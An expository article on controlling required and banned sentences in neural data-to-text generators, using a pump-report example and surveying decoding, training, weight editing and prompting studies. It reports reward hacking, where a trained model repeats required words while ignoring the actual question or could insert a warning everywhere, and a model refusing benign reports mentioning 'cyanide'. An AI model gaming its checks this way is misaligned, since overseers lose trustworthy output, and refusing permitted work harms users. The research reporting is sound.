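# Forcing or forbidding sentences in neural data-to-text generation

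## Data-to-text generators and rules about sentences

Data-to-text generation produces written text from structured data such as tables, sensor readings or database records. It is part of natural language generation, a field that also includes machine translation and summarisation, which start from text instead. Weather services, newsrooms, hospitals and industrial firms use data-to-text systems when they need more reports than people can write. Sharma, Gogineni and Ramakrishnan (2022) report in *Innovations in Neural Data-to-text Generation* that Bloomberg News generates a third of its content with an in-house system called Cyborg.

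In 2014 the company Arria built a weather forecast writer for the UK Met Office, intended to cover 5,000 locations. *Natural Language Generation* (Reiter, 2024) reprints the system's text for Heathrow airport. The input was a table of predicted values at different times of day, including a temperature of 4 °C at midnight and a chance of rain below 5% for the whole period. Part of the output reads "Staying dry, but becoming cloudier from early evening and into Thursday", and the last sentence is "Light winds throughout."

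Organisations that commission such reports often want control over individual sentences, for reasons of safety, liability or house style. A sentence rule is a client's requirement that a given sentence be included or left out, either in every report or only when the data meet a condition, called the rule's trigger. The BBC's automated stories on the 2019 UK general election give an idea of rules without and with a trigger. The Vauxhall story, which Reiter quotes in full, ends with the statement that it "was created using some automation", which is true whatever the result. Another sentence names the candidates who lost their £500 deposits, and it makes sense only if somebody polled under 5%.

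### The pump report

Sentence rules matter most in fault-critical reports, where one wrong, missing or unwanted sentence can cause serious harm or liability. Suppose that a factory's monitoring system issues a report on a pump from three values: a bearing temperature of 96 °C, a limit of 90 °C for that temperature, and a vibration level of 4.1 mm/s. The client sets two rules. Whenever the temperature exceeds the limit, the report must contain the sentence "Stop the pump before inspection." And no report may contain "safe to operate". An acceptable text would be:

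> The bearing temperature is 96 °C, which is 6 °C above its limit. Vibration is 4.1 mm/s. Stop the pump before inspection.

This pump example is invented, but similar systems exist. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) describes one that classifies bearing faults from a vibration signal and passes the result, as a fixed set of fields, to a language model that writes the maintenance report.

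### Rule-based generators

In a rule-based generator, developers write explicit rules or templates that determine content and wording. Larger systems work in stages. Reiter explains these stages with DrivingFeedback, a simplified system that reads a car's speed and street once a second and comments on the driving. The speed limit is 30 mph on both streets in his data.

1. Signal analysis looks for patterns in the raw numbers. It finds two stretches of speeding on King Street and one on St Machar Drive. A single reading of exactly 30 in the middle of the first stretch counts as GPS noise, so it does not split the stretch in two.
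2. Data interpretation turns patterns into insights. It groups the two King Street stretches into one cluster with two incidents and a top speed of 35.
3. Document planning selects and orders the insights. It keeps the King Street cluster and drops St Machar Drive, where the car reached only 32.
4. Microplanning picks the words: "you" as the subject, "speed" in the past tense, "twice" for the two incidents.
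5. Surface realisation takes care of the grammar and produces "You sped twice on King Street."

Small jobs do not need five stages. A template, which is a sentence with slots and perhaps a few if-then branches, can go from data to text in one step. Reiter's example for basketball results writes that the winner "destroyed" the loser if the margin is 20 points or more and "edged" the loser if it is under five. The pump client's first rule fits the same mould:

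> if temperature > limit, write "Stop the pump before inspection."

Once a developer adds that line, the sentence appears in every report on an overheated bearing unless a later step alters it. For the second rule, the developer can read the templates and check that none produces "safe to operate".

This control takes a lot of labour. In *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG*, Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis (2024) write that traditional systems are faithful to the input by design, have a regulated style and respond quickly. They also find that these systems scale badly, because new kinds of response need new templates and templates from one domain may not suit another. Reiter says that a large system may need thousands of rules.

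### Neural generators

A neural generator is a trained network, such as a large language model, that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its vocabulary usually has between about ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026).

Developers can obtain such a generator in three ways. They can train a network from scratch on pairs of data and text, which takes a great deal of material. They can fine-tune an existing language model by continuing its training on a smaller set of pairs; Facebook used 25,000 for a system that answers questions about the weather. Or they can give a general-purpose model the data and a written request, known as a prompt, without any further training. In all three cases, the network chooses which readings to mention and how to word them in a single process, with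 no separate stage that a developer can access. Sharma and colleagues describe this as joint learning of "what to say" and "how to say it".

What the network computes is a probability for each possible next token, given the data and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

> p(text | data) = p(token 1 | data) × p(token 2 | data, token 1) × p(token 3 | data, tokens 1 and 2) × …

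At each step the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which can be any number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers over all tokens. The probabilities add up to one, and none is exactly zero, because no power of e is zero. A trained network therefore doesn't exclude any token unless a constraint is added. When the bearing is at 96 °C, "safe" may be a very improbable continuation of "The pump is", but its probability is still above zero.

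Training adjusts the network to make the texts in its training data probable. This objective doesn't include the state of an actual pump, so Aboulalaâ concludes that high probability means a text is typical, not that it is correct.

### From probabilities to text

Decoding is the procedure that turns token probabilities into an actual text, and the choice of procedure can decide whether a required sentence appears at all. Suppose that the network has reported the pump's readings and is about to begin its last sentence. It gives "The" a probability of 0.55 and "Stop" 0.45. After "The", the likeliest ending is "bearing is running hot.", at 0.30, with the rest spread thinly over many others. After "Stop", the ending "the pump before inspection." has 0.90. If each ending counts as a single step, to keep the arithmetic short, the two complete sentences have these probabilities:

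- "The bearing is running hot.": 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.165
- "Stop the pump before inspection.": 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. It begins with "The" and so never reaches the client's sentence, even though that sentence is by far the more probable of the two. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) say the main drawback of greedy search is that it misses probable words that come after a less probable one.

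Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step. With a beam of two, it keeps both openings and produces "Stop the pump before inspection." It may still miss the most probable text, since it can discard that text's opening along the way. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities. Each added token lowers the total, so an uncorrected search favours short texts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual remedy of dividing the total by a power of the text's length.

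Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the client's sentence appears in about 40% of runs on identical data. Several settings change that figure. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of opening with "Stop" falls from 45% to 40%. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. With p at 0.5, that set contains only "The", so "Stop" cannot begin the sentence.

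So given the same readings, the same network produces the required sentence every time, never, or in two runs out of five, depending only on the decoding procedure. None of these procedures takes the client's rule into account. Others do, by searching for texts that contain a phrase or by blocking tokens during generation.

### Four different requests

"Always include this" and "never write that" cover four requests, which differ in what a program has to check.

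- A verbatim sentence in every report. The exact words must be there whatever the data. A program can check this by searching the text.
- A verbatim sentence under a trigger. "Stop the pump before inspection." is of this type. The check needs the data as well as the text.
- A banned string. A given sequence of characters must not occur anywhere. Again a search is enough.
- A banned meaning. The report must not convey a certain message in any wording. No search for fixed words can settle this, because there is no complete list of the wordings.

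*Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2022) calls a testable statement about the input a condition and a testable statement about the output a constraint. For example, "the temperature is above 90 °C" is a condition, and "the report contains the stop sentence" is a constraint. A triggered rule combines the two by applying the constraint when the condition is met. A neural generator may break this rule by treating 96 °C as normal and leaving the warning out. It may also recognise the fault but write "Shut the pump down before you inspect it", which is good advice but breaks the rule if the stop sentence must appear verbatim.

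The client's wording also says "whenever the limit is exceeded" rather than "only when", so it allows a report to order a stop below the limit. A report that orders a stop at 70 °C follows the rule as written but takes a healthy pump out of service.

The two bans are the easiest requests to confuse. A client who forbids "safe to operate" may mean those exact characters or any assurance that the pump can run. Four possible sentences show how much the two readings differ.

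| Sentence in the pump report | Banned string "safe to operate" | Banned meaning: the pump may run |
|---|---|---|
| The pump is safe to operate. | breaks it | breaks it |
| The pump can keep running. | passes | breaks it |
| The pump is not safe to operate. | breaks it | passes |
| Stop the pump before inspection. | passes | passes |

"The pump can keep running" is the dangerous case, because a text search finds none of the forbidden words in it. The sentence still gives the operator exactly the assurance that the client wanted to keep out. The third sentence shows the opposite error, since the string ban removes a correct warning. A plain character search would also reject "unsafe to operate", which contains the banned string. The stop sentence does not prevent the false assurance either, because a report can contain "Stop the pump before inspection." word for word along with a statement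 that the pump can keep running until Friday.

The bearing-fault study found the same divide. It used a language model with 7 billion parameters to write 200 reports from a prompt of about 1,100 tokens that contained eight rules. All 200 reports had the required sections and reproduced the numbers correctly. However, 12% contained claims that the data did not support, which the prompt had explicitly forbidden, and the figure was still 10% after a sample report was added to the prompt. These claims included invented estimates of how long the bearing would last. Human raters had to read the reports to find them, since an unsupported claim has no fixed wording.

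### Hard constraints, soft constraints and satisfaction rates

A hard constraint is a requirement that every output meets by construction, while a soft constraint is one that the system is only more likely to meet. Definitions in the literature vary slightly. Gârbacea and Mei call generation hard-constrained when a yes-or-no test rules out every text that fails, and soft-constrained when the text need only be close in meaning to what the user asked for. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) contrasts conditions that must hold exactly, such as that a program compiles, with graded scores that guide the generator towards them. In either usage, a rule's type doesn't depend on how strongly the client feels about it, so "Never write this" in capital letters in a prompt is still a soft constraint.

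A constraint is hard if an argument shows that it holds for every possible output. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) gives a short argument of this kind for rules written as finite automata, simple machines that read a text token by token and track whether the rule has been met or broken. At the final step, the method gives probability zero to every token that would leave the text outside the permitted set, so it cannot produce such a text. The method also uses estimates of how likely a partial text is to end up in the permitted set, but the proof holds even if those estimates are poor. The proof assumes that at least one permitted token has positive probability at every step. The guarantee covers only what the automaton encodes, so an automaton that forbids the string "safe to operate" still allows a paraphrase such as "can keep running".

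The natural measure for soft constraints is the satisfaction rate, the share of outputs that meet a sentence rule. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports rates for simple bans, with 120 responses per model and ban. Told to avoid the word "the", Llama 3.1 8B complied in 92.5% of responses and Qwen 2.5 7B in 99.2%. Told to avoid colons, the Llama model complied in only 65.8%, because it kept writing headings such as "Step 1:". Both models are small by current standards, but the difference in Llama's compliance with two equally simple bans is a reason to measure each rule separately.

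*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports two rates for outputs with several rules: the average rate per rule and the strict rate, which is the share of outputs that meet all their rules. Across 15 models given eight instructions at a time, the average was about 41% and the strict rate 5.7%. Many of Vasileva's instructions, such as avoiding a letter of the alphabet throughout, are harder than a pump client's. Easy rules also produce a gap, though a smaller one. If two rules each hold in 98% of reports and fail independently, both hold in 96%.

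The satisfaction rate of a triggered rule should also be calculated over only the reports where the trigger applies. Suppose a plant issues 1,000 pump reports, 50 of them concern an overheated bearing, and 10 of those 50 lack the stop sentence. The satisfaction rate is 99% over all reports, because the other 950 satisfy the rule automatically. It is 80% over the 50 reports where the trigger applies, and this is the rate that matters to an operator dealing with an overheated bearing.

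A soft constraint does not guarantee that a generator will follow a rule, even when a test finds no violations. In the bearing-fault study, fine-tuning reduced the number of reports with fabricated quantities to zero out of 200. At the usual 95% confidence level, this result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

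## What clients ask for and why a trained network resists the edit

### The evidence that clients want control

The most direct testimony comes from Ehud Reiter, whose book supplied the driving-feedback example. He was for some years chief scientist at Arria, the company behind the Met Office forecast writer. In *ML is Used More if it Does Not Limit Control*, Reiter (2019) wrote that Arria's clients want systems they can customise, configure and control, and that most do not want "black boxes". In his account, clients don't object to machine learning itself and are happy for a trained classifier to choose between "a" and "an", but they want to decide content and terminology themselves.

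Reiter (2021), in *NLG Systems Must be Customisable*, described two systems that he believed fell out of use after three or four years, partly because they were hard to modify. FoG wrote weather forecasts for Canada's weather service, and a later system, which used machine learning, wrote financial news for Thomson Reuters. Forecasters and journalists could correct individual texts before they went out, but only developers could change the software. This problem is not specific to neural networks, since FoG ran on rules and its users had no access to them.

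This is one expert's account, and he worked for a vendor of rule-based systems. He acknowledges that he lacked complete information about FoG and Thomson Reuters, and that lack of control was only part of his explanation. *Navigating the text generation revolution* (Dale, 2023) confirms that FoG went out of use in the mid-1990s but gives no reason, and Dale too once worked for Arria and holds shares in it. Lack of maintenance can also end a system. *Maintaining NLG Systems* (Reiter, 2024) describes two rule-based systems from Reiter's own research, one for weather forecasts and one for a hospital, whose users wanted to keep them but gave them up after the academics stopped maintaining the software.

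Another Canadian system, SCRIBE, fits Reiter's explanation better. According to the Meteorological Service of Canada, forecasters have used it for nearly three decades and can change its weather data on screen before it writes the forecast. But they don't edit the wording rules, and the service now complains that the system's rules hinder innovation.

The BBC's election stories show what control means to a client. In December 2019 the broadcaster used Arria's software to produce 689 stories about constituency results, 40 of them in Welsh. BBC News Labs' *General election 2019* (2019) explains that the team wrote logic to select sentences according to whether a party had held, lost or gained the seat, and revised it with colleagues who cover politics. Molumby's *Publishing semi-automated content at the BBC* (2020) describes several versions going through many levels of editorial approval.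 Senior editors gained confidence from seeing sample stories for different scenarios and old election results run through the template. Reiter's *Election results* presents the project as a case of journalists wanting to be in charge, but also notes that the BBC had never published such stories before, so it had no texts on which to train a network.

People without ties to Arria describe a similar market, though they talk more about reliability than about editing. Strobelt, Kinley and colleagues (2021), in *GenNI*, write that neural systems often "go off-script", so many developers use hand-written rules. According to *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025), rule-based and hybrid systems are still common because industry needs reliable output. Dale heard much the same from ten vendors in 2023. Most used language models only to help a person write templates, since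 a person can check a template once but cannot check thousands of finished texts. One vendor, 2TXT, tried generating product descriptions directly from data with a GPT model, but found so many unsupported statements, at least in German, that the cost of checking made the product uneconomic.

Language models have improved a great deal since then, and Dale himself expected the reliability advantage of rules to shrink. There is broad evidence that businesses want dependable wording, but the evidence that they abandon systems because they cannot edit them comes mostly from Reiter.

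### Wording that the law requires or forbids

Some sentence rules come from a regulator, so the client has no choice about them. In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must write to the owners. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Notification* (2022), the road-safety regulator's rules for these letters, prescribes part of the text word for word. The letter must have "IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL" at the top, in capitals and in larger type than the rest. An opening statement must begin "This notice is sent to you in accordance with" and then name the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act.

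The sentence after that depends on what is wrong with the vehicles. If they have a defect, the manufacturer must use one prescribed statement, with slots for its own name and the vehicles concerned. If they fail to meet a federal safety standard, it must use a different one.

The regulator also forbids a letter about a defect from containing "any statement or implication that there is no defect", so the ban covers meaning, whatever the wording. Even "You can go on driving as usual" might well count as such an implication. However, a manufacturer that thinks some of the vehicles may not have the defect is allowed to say so. A letter that breaks any of these requirements violates the Act.

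A template is good enough for a recall letter, which is nearly identical for every owner. The same kinds of rules are harder to apply to a report whose content changes with each set of readings, and harder still when a neural network writes it.

### Why there is no line to edit

The pump client's stop sentence takes one line in a rule-based program. A developer can test that line with bearing temperatures of 90 °C and 91 °C, and delete it if the client's lawyers change their minds.

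A neural network has no corresponding line. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights, and the same weights help produce many different sentences. In each layer of the network, thousands of small units called neurons add to a running total, and the final total determines the score of every token. A single neuron may matter little. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) gave a model the opening words of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a", and removed the contribution of a neuron involved in the continuation. The model still continued with the same words.

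What a network does have is a probability for the sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Take a sentence of 20 tokens, roughly the length of the recall letter's opening statement, and suppose that every token has the same probability given the ones before it:

| Probability of each token | Probability of the whole sentence |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82 |
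| 0.9995 | 0.9995²⁰ ≈ 0.99 |

A network that samples its output and gives each token of the sentence a probability of 0.99 would still fail to write the sentence in 18 reports out of 100. Cutting that to one in 100 requires a probability of about 0.9995 for each token.

Token probabilities vary more in real sentences than they do here. Once a network has written "Stop the pump before", the word "inspection" may be almost certain, and most of the risk is that the network won't start the sentence. Greedy decoding would produce the sentence every time in all three rows, because a token with a probability above 0.5 is always the most likely choice. But that holds only for this input. A slightly different temperature reading, or a different sentence earlier in the report, changes the probabilities and may make another token more likely, and nobody can test every combination of readings in advance.

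Strobelt and colleagues tried to give users something to edit. Their network first picks a label for each word, from a small set it has learned, and then picks the word. Users can restrict the sequence of labels, for instance to make the network mention a restaurant's name and type of food and leave out its location. But each label stands for a cluster of words, so users who set the labels still don't control the exact wording.

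Developers have several ways of changing what a trained network writes, some with large effects. These methods shift probabilities, and the shift rarely affects only one sentence. Reiter (2016), in *Natural Language Generation and Machine Learning*, called unwanted behaviour in a deep-learning system "effectively impossible to fix", which is too strong today.

### Retraining on edited texts

The most obvious remedy is to correct the training data. A developer goes through the pump reports, adds the stop sentence wherever the bearing was above its limit, deletes every "safe to operate", and trains the network further on the result. This fine-tuning can work well, as it did against fabricated quantities in the bearing-fault study.

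Its first limitation is the supply of examples. If 50 of 1,000 reports are about an overheated bearing, only those 50 show the network when to write the stop sentence, and perhaps two or three of them involve a temperature close to the limit. The network has to infer the threshold from these cases, whereas the rule-based program contains it.

More options make the problem worse. Reiter suggested in 2021 that a developer could add a client's configuration choices to the training input, but warned that even a modest number of them could produce a thousand or a million variants of a text. Ten yes-or-no options allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. A network may generalise to combinations it has never seen, so the training set need not contain them all, but somebody has to test whether it does so. A rule-based system has just as many combinations to test, but its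 developers write each option only once.

Reiter's example was a journalist who wants company news to mention when a firm belongs to a sector "hit hard by Covid". The logic is simple, since a program only has to look the sector up in a list. Yet Reiter had no idea how to make the change in a neural system, except perhaps by updating the training data, which could be an enormous job. He was hardly more satisfied with rule-based systems, because the editing tools he had seen for non-developers still required people to think like developers. In practice, the journalist might have to ask a developer for help with either kind of system.

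Even with plenty of examples, training does not make a sentence certain. The usual procedure raises the score of each correct token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the probability approaches one but never reaches it.

A change of model can also undo the result. In 2024, Reiter pointed out that commercial models such as GPT change over time, and that an update meant as an improvement can break a client's configuration. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the share of medical answers with a disclaimer, across language models from five companies, fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. No client had ordered these disclaimers, but a hospital that relied on them would have lost nearly all of them without changing anything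 itself.

### Penalising unwanted text

Ordinary training has no direct way to express a ban. If "safe to operate" is missing from the training reports, the network gets no explicit signal that the phrase is forbidden; it only sees other phrases in its place. Penalty training adds that signal. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, trace it to a method from 2020 called unlikelihood training, which was designed to discourage faults such as endless repetition. For an unwanted token with probability p, the method adds this penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

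> penalty = −log(1 − p)

The penalty is large when a token's probability p is close to one and almost zero when p is small. It is 0.22 when p is 0.2, and 0.001 when p is 0.001. The downward push on the token's score is proportional to p, so it also shrinks as p falls. Training therefore does less to suppress a banned phrase as the phrase becomes rarer.

The developer also has to decide which token to penalize. Penalizing "safe" everywhere would make "Keep a safe distance from the shaft" less likely. Penalizing "operate" only after "safe to" is more precise, but it doesn't prevent "safe to run." Because the probabilities of all tokens add up to one, making the banned word less likely makes other words more likely, and some of them may convey the same message. Paech and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which models replaced banned words with slightly different spellings or related forms.

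Side effects are most likely when the network strongly favours the phrase the client dislikes. Paech and colleagues explain that the phrase's score must then fall a long way before another phrase scores higher, and such large changes can damage the rest of the model.

### Preference and reward training

Preference training uses comparisons. For each set of pump readings, the developer supplies one report that follows the client's rules and one that breaks them. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation or DPO, increases the gap between the two relative to the original model:

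> gap = log(new p(good) / old p(good)) − log(new p(bad) / old p(bad))

This formula doesn't require the good report to become more probable. Suppose both reports start with a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the good one to 0.08 and the bad one to 0.01. The gap has widened, so by DPO's measure training has succeeded, even though the network is now less likely to write the report the client wanted. The lost probability has gone to texts the developer never compared. Paech and colleagues list this among DPO's known failures, along with a loss of variety in the output.

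Final token preference optimisation (FTPO) is a gentler alternative to direct preference optimisation (DPO) that acts at the point where a banned phrase would begin. Training lowers the score of the phrase's first token relative to several acceptable alternatives until these lead by a set margin, and it keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values. In a test that aimed to remove between 2,000 and 8,000 overused phrases from fiction written by Google's Gemma 3 12B, FTPO reduced their frequency by 83–92% and kept writing quality within 1% of the original. DPO reduced their frequency by 80–82% and lowered quality by 6 to 15 points on a 100-point scale.

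Training a model to avoid a pump client's one banned phrase may well be easier than training it to avoid thousands. But a 90% reduction would still be too little for a fault-critical report. If a model wrote "safe to operate" in 1,000 of 100,000 reports before training, 100 would still contain it afterward.

Reward training needs no prepared pairs. The network writes several reports for the same readings, a program checks each one, and training makes the successful ones more probable. This suits sentence rules well because a few lines of code can test whether the stop sentence is there. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, applied the method to rules about wording, length and format. Their main experiment used Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model's success rate on keyword rules, such as including or avoiding a given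 word, rose from 79% to 95%. With the same prompts and rules, reward training scored about 90% on a standard test of instruction following, compared with about 80% for DPO.

The improvement came at the expense of the answers themselves:

| Test, score in % | Before | Reward for rules only | Reward for rules and quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of rule (IFEval) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| New kinds of rule (IFBench) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
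| General answer quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

In one failure, a mathematics prompt asked for the most profitable price of a pot of flowers and required certain words, including "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model repeated the required words in bold type and never addressed the pricing question. Pyatkin and colleagues then added a second reward for general quality. This restored most of the lost quality, but erased more than half of the gain on familiar rules and about three quarters of the gain on new ones.

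A network that writes pump reports could exploit its reward in a less obvious way. If the checking program tests only that reports of hot bearings include the stop sentence, the network can get full marks by including that sentence in every report. The developer would also have to reward the network for leaving it out of normal reports.

Obeying a ban on a meaning is harder to reward, because no short program can check for it. *VerIF* (2025) combines program checks with a second language model as judge, and scores 84.5% on the same test of familiar rules, compared with 74.7% without the judge. A judge makes it possible to train on such bans, but its mistakes also enter the training signal.

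Reward training also yields less information about a rule as the network gets better at following it. Pyatkin and colleagues had the model write 16 answers to each prompt, and their method learns from the differences in reward between them. Once a network includes the stop sentence in 99.9% of reports, all 16 will contain it about 98% of the time, since 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 0.98. The network learns nothing about the rule from those batches because the answers don't differ on it, and the remaining failures rarely appear in training.

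### Editing the weights directly

Weight editing comes closest to changing a line in a program. The developer finds and alters the weights that contribute most to a particular output, instead of training on many examples. Early methods such as ROME and MEMIT replace one stated fact with another. Hakimi and colleagues developed a version for exact wording, to stop a model from reproducing passages from its training data.

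Their method looks for neurons that help produce a token of the unwanted passage. Each neuron contributes a fixed vector multiplied by its current activation. The method changes this vector to favour the token less, while trying to leave its effect on every other token unchanged. It needs no further training, and the edited model runs as fast as before.

The researchers tried this on 634 passages of 20 tokens that OLMo-7B had been reproducing closely. After each edit they generated 21 continuations with greedy decoding, beam search and sampling, and counted the passage as recovered if any continuation still resembled it closely. They could recover 24% of the passages after up to five vector changes per passage, but only 2% after up to 20. With greedy decoding alone, the figures would have been 15% and 1%, so a developer who tests an edit with a single decoding method may overestimate how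 well it works.

The edits also damaged other sentences that needed the same words. In contexts where the original model had correctly predicted one of the edited tokens, the edited model was wrong in 19% of cases after the lighter edit and 53% after the heavier one. The lighter edit changed scores on general tests by less than 0.4 percentage points. For the pump client, an edit against "safe to operate" could therefore spoil "Keep a safe distance" without noticeably changing the model's overall scores.

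The effects of edits also accumulate. Hakimi and colleagues applied 100 edits in sequence to the same model and tracked its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, which started at about 17. After 50 of the lighter edits it had risen by only 1.3, but after 100 it had risen by 53 on average. The increase depended heavily on the order, since the same 100 edits raised perplexity by 1.5 in one order and by 108 in another. An older method, REVS, was far more stable over 100 edits but left 26% of the passages recoverable, compared with 4% for the new method. On three other models, REVS also suppressed more passages than the new method.

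Other studies have found similar breakdowns. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) repeatedly edited code-writing models to update their knowledge of programming interfaces. With ROME, MEMIT and two similar methods, the share of tasks solved within five attempts fell to zero in most settings, and one model's output degenerated into "defdefdef". With another method, GRACE, models still solved 52% to 58% of tasks. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) reports progress with factual edits, but stopped at 5,000 on one 7-billion-parameter model because further edits made it collapse. In tests with 10,000 edits, *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) found that existing methods were much more stable when they made many edits together than in small batches.

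A client with five sentence rules would need far fewer than 5,000 edits, so collapse is the lesser worry. The more basic difficulty is that these methods change facts or suppress known passages, while the pump client's first rule makes a sentence depend on a numerical comparison. An edit that only made "Stop the pump before inspection." more probable would make it more probable for healthy pumps too.

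Editing the network is better suited to forbidding a sentence than to forcing one, but the edit still only lowers the sentence's score. Hakimi and colleagues caution that a different prompt or a longer search may recover a passage that they could not. Their test also looked for similar wording, so a model that expressed the same information in other words would have passed.

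## Stating the rule in a prompt

When a general-purpose language model writes the reports, the developer can simply tell it the client's rules. The pump client's two rules become two lines at the top of the prompt, ahead of the readings:

> If the bearing temperature exceeds its limit, include the sentence "Stop the pump before inspection."
> Never write "safe to operate".

This restores much of the convenience of a rule-based program. The client can read the rules, change them in a minute and delete them again, and nobody has to retrain anything. But the network receives the instruction as more input tokens, just as it receives the readings:

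> p(next token | data, instruction, tokens so far)

The instruction can greatly change token probabilities, but it cannot lower a banned token's probability to 0 or raise a required token's to 1, so the constraint remains soft.

### Required sentences

IFEval, the test of familiar rules from the reward-training experiments, has 541 prompts with one to three rules each. By mid-2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored over 80% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that developers had tuned their models to its 25 kinds of rule, and built IFBench with 58 new kinds. Two leading models at the time, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page now lists top scores of 83.3% for Grok 4.3 and 82.9% for MiniMax-M3.

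Such scores are a poor guide to how well a model will follow a rule about a stop sentence. IFBench includes rules that a pump client would not need, such as using only words whose length is a prime number. IFScale is closer to the client's request, because the model must write a business report that contains a list of given words. Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, where the best of 20 models included 68% of the words on a list of 500. Arize, a company that sells monitoring software, reran the test a year later for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* and found that newer models included all 500. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% on lists of up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. Only exact matches counted, so "customers" did not count as "customer".

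The newer models also failed in new ways. Claude Opus 4.7 returned errors instead of reports when the list contained certain combinations of words, such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". A chemical plant's pump reports might well mention cyanide. With very long lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped early with an apology.

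Requiring one sentence is much easier on a model than requiring 500 words, but a real prompt usually also sets the length, layout, tone and units. In Vasileva's tests, the 15 models included the required words 98% of the time when that was the only rule, but 80% of the time on average across prompts with one to 12 rules. The order of the rules made almost no difference, and telling three of the models to plan their answer first did not consistently help.

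It may help to say where in the report the sentence belongs. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, had models draft documents under rules about required and banned keywords, language, capitals and content. Some prompts attached each rule to a named section, and others applied every rule to the whole text. The scores are roughly the average share of rules met:

| Model | Rules tied to sections | Rules for the whole text |
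|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

All five models still did better with section rules when the comparison covered only prompts with ten rules or fewer. Scope may not fully explain this, because the section prompts listed their rules as bullet points and the others ran them together in prose. A language model also judged the content rules, and its judgments agreed only moderately well with those of human raters. Still, the advice is easy to follow, since the developer can ask for a section headed "Required action" and attach the stop sentence to it. A ban can't be limited to one section in this way, because it has to hold everywhere in the report.

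Neither Vasileva nor Goldstein and colleagues tested rules with a trigger. In the pump prompt, the model also has to compare 96 with 90 correctly, but the developer can have a line of ordinary code do this instead. The code adds the instruction to the prompt only when the bearing is too hot, so the rule the model sees never contains an "if".

### Banned words

To forbid a phrase, the developer normally has to write it into the prompt, so the unwanted words become part of the model's input. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured the effects of this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The figures here are from a corrected version, for which Rana reran all the experiments.

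Each of the 2,500 prompts asks for one word and has one obvious answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana first measured the probability of that answer without any ban and called it the semantic pressure, P₀. It includes different capitalisations of the word but not longer words such as "Parisian". Rana then added an instruction not to use that word anywhere in the answer, drew 16 answers to each prompt, 40,000 in all, and counted how many contained the banned word.

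| Probability of the word without the ban (P₀) | Prompts | Answers that broke the ban |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 44% |

A logistic curve summarises the trend:

> p(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

This type of formula turns any number into a probability. The 2.95 sets the violation rate at 5% for a word the model would never have used (P₀ = 0). The 2.76 determines how fast the rate climbs from there, to 17% at P₀ = 0.5 and 45% at P₀ = 1. The curve predicts averages well but is much worse at predicting individual prompts, which vary widely at the same pressure.

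The ban helped a lot in the bottom row, where words that the model would otherwise have produced at least 80% of the time appeared 44% of the time. The top row is more worrying for a client who wants to ban a phrase just in case. Rana classed a prompt as a failure if the model's most probable answer broke the ban. Of the 1,004 prompts at low pressure, 62 were failures, and in these the ban had raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average. In the other 942, it had lowered the probability by only 0.02, because the probability was already low. The average change over the whole group was therefore close to zero.

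Across all pressures, the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the 624 failures and in 13% of the 1,876 successes. So naming a word can prime the model to use it, but this accounts for a minority of failures. In another 40% of failures, the ban reduced the word's probability by more than 0.1, but the word remained the most likely. In the remaining third, the probability changed little.

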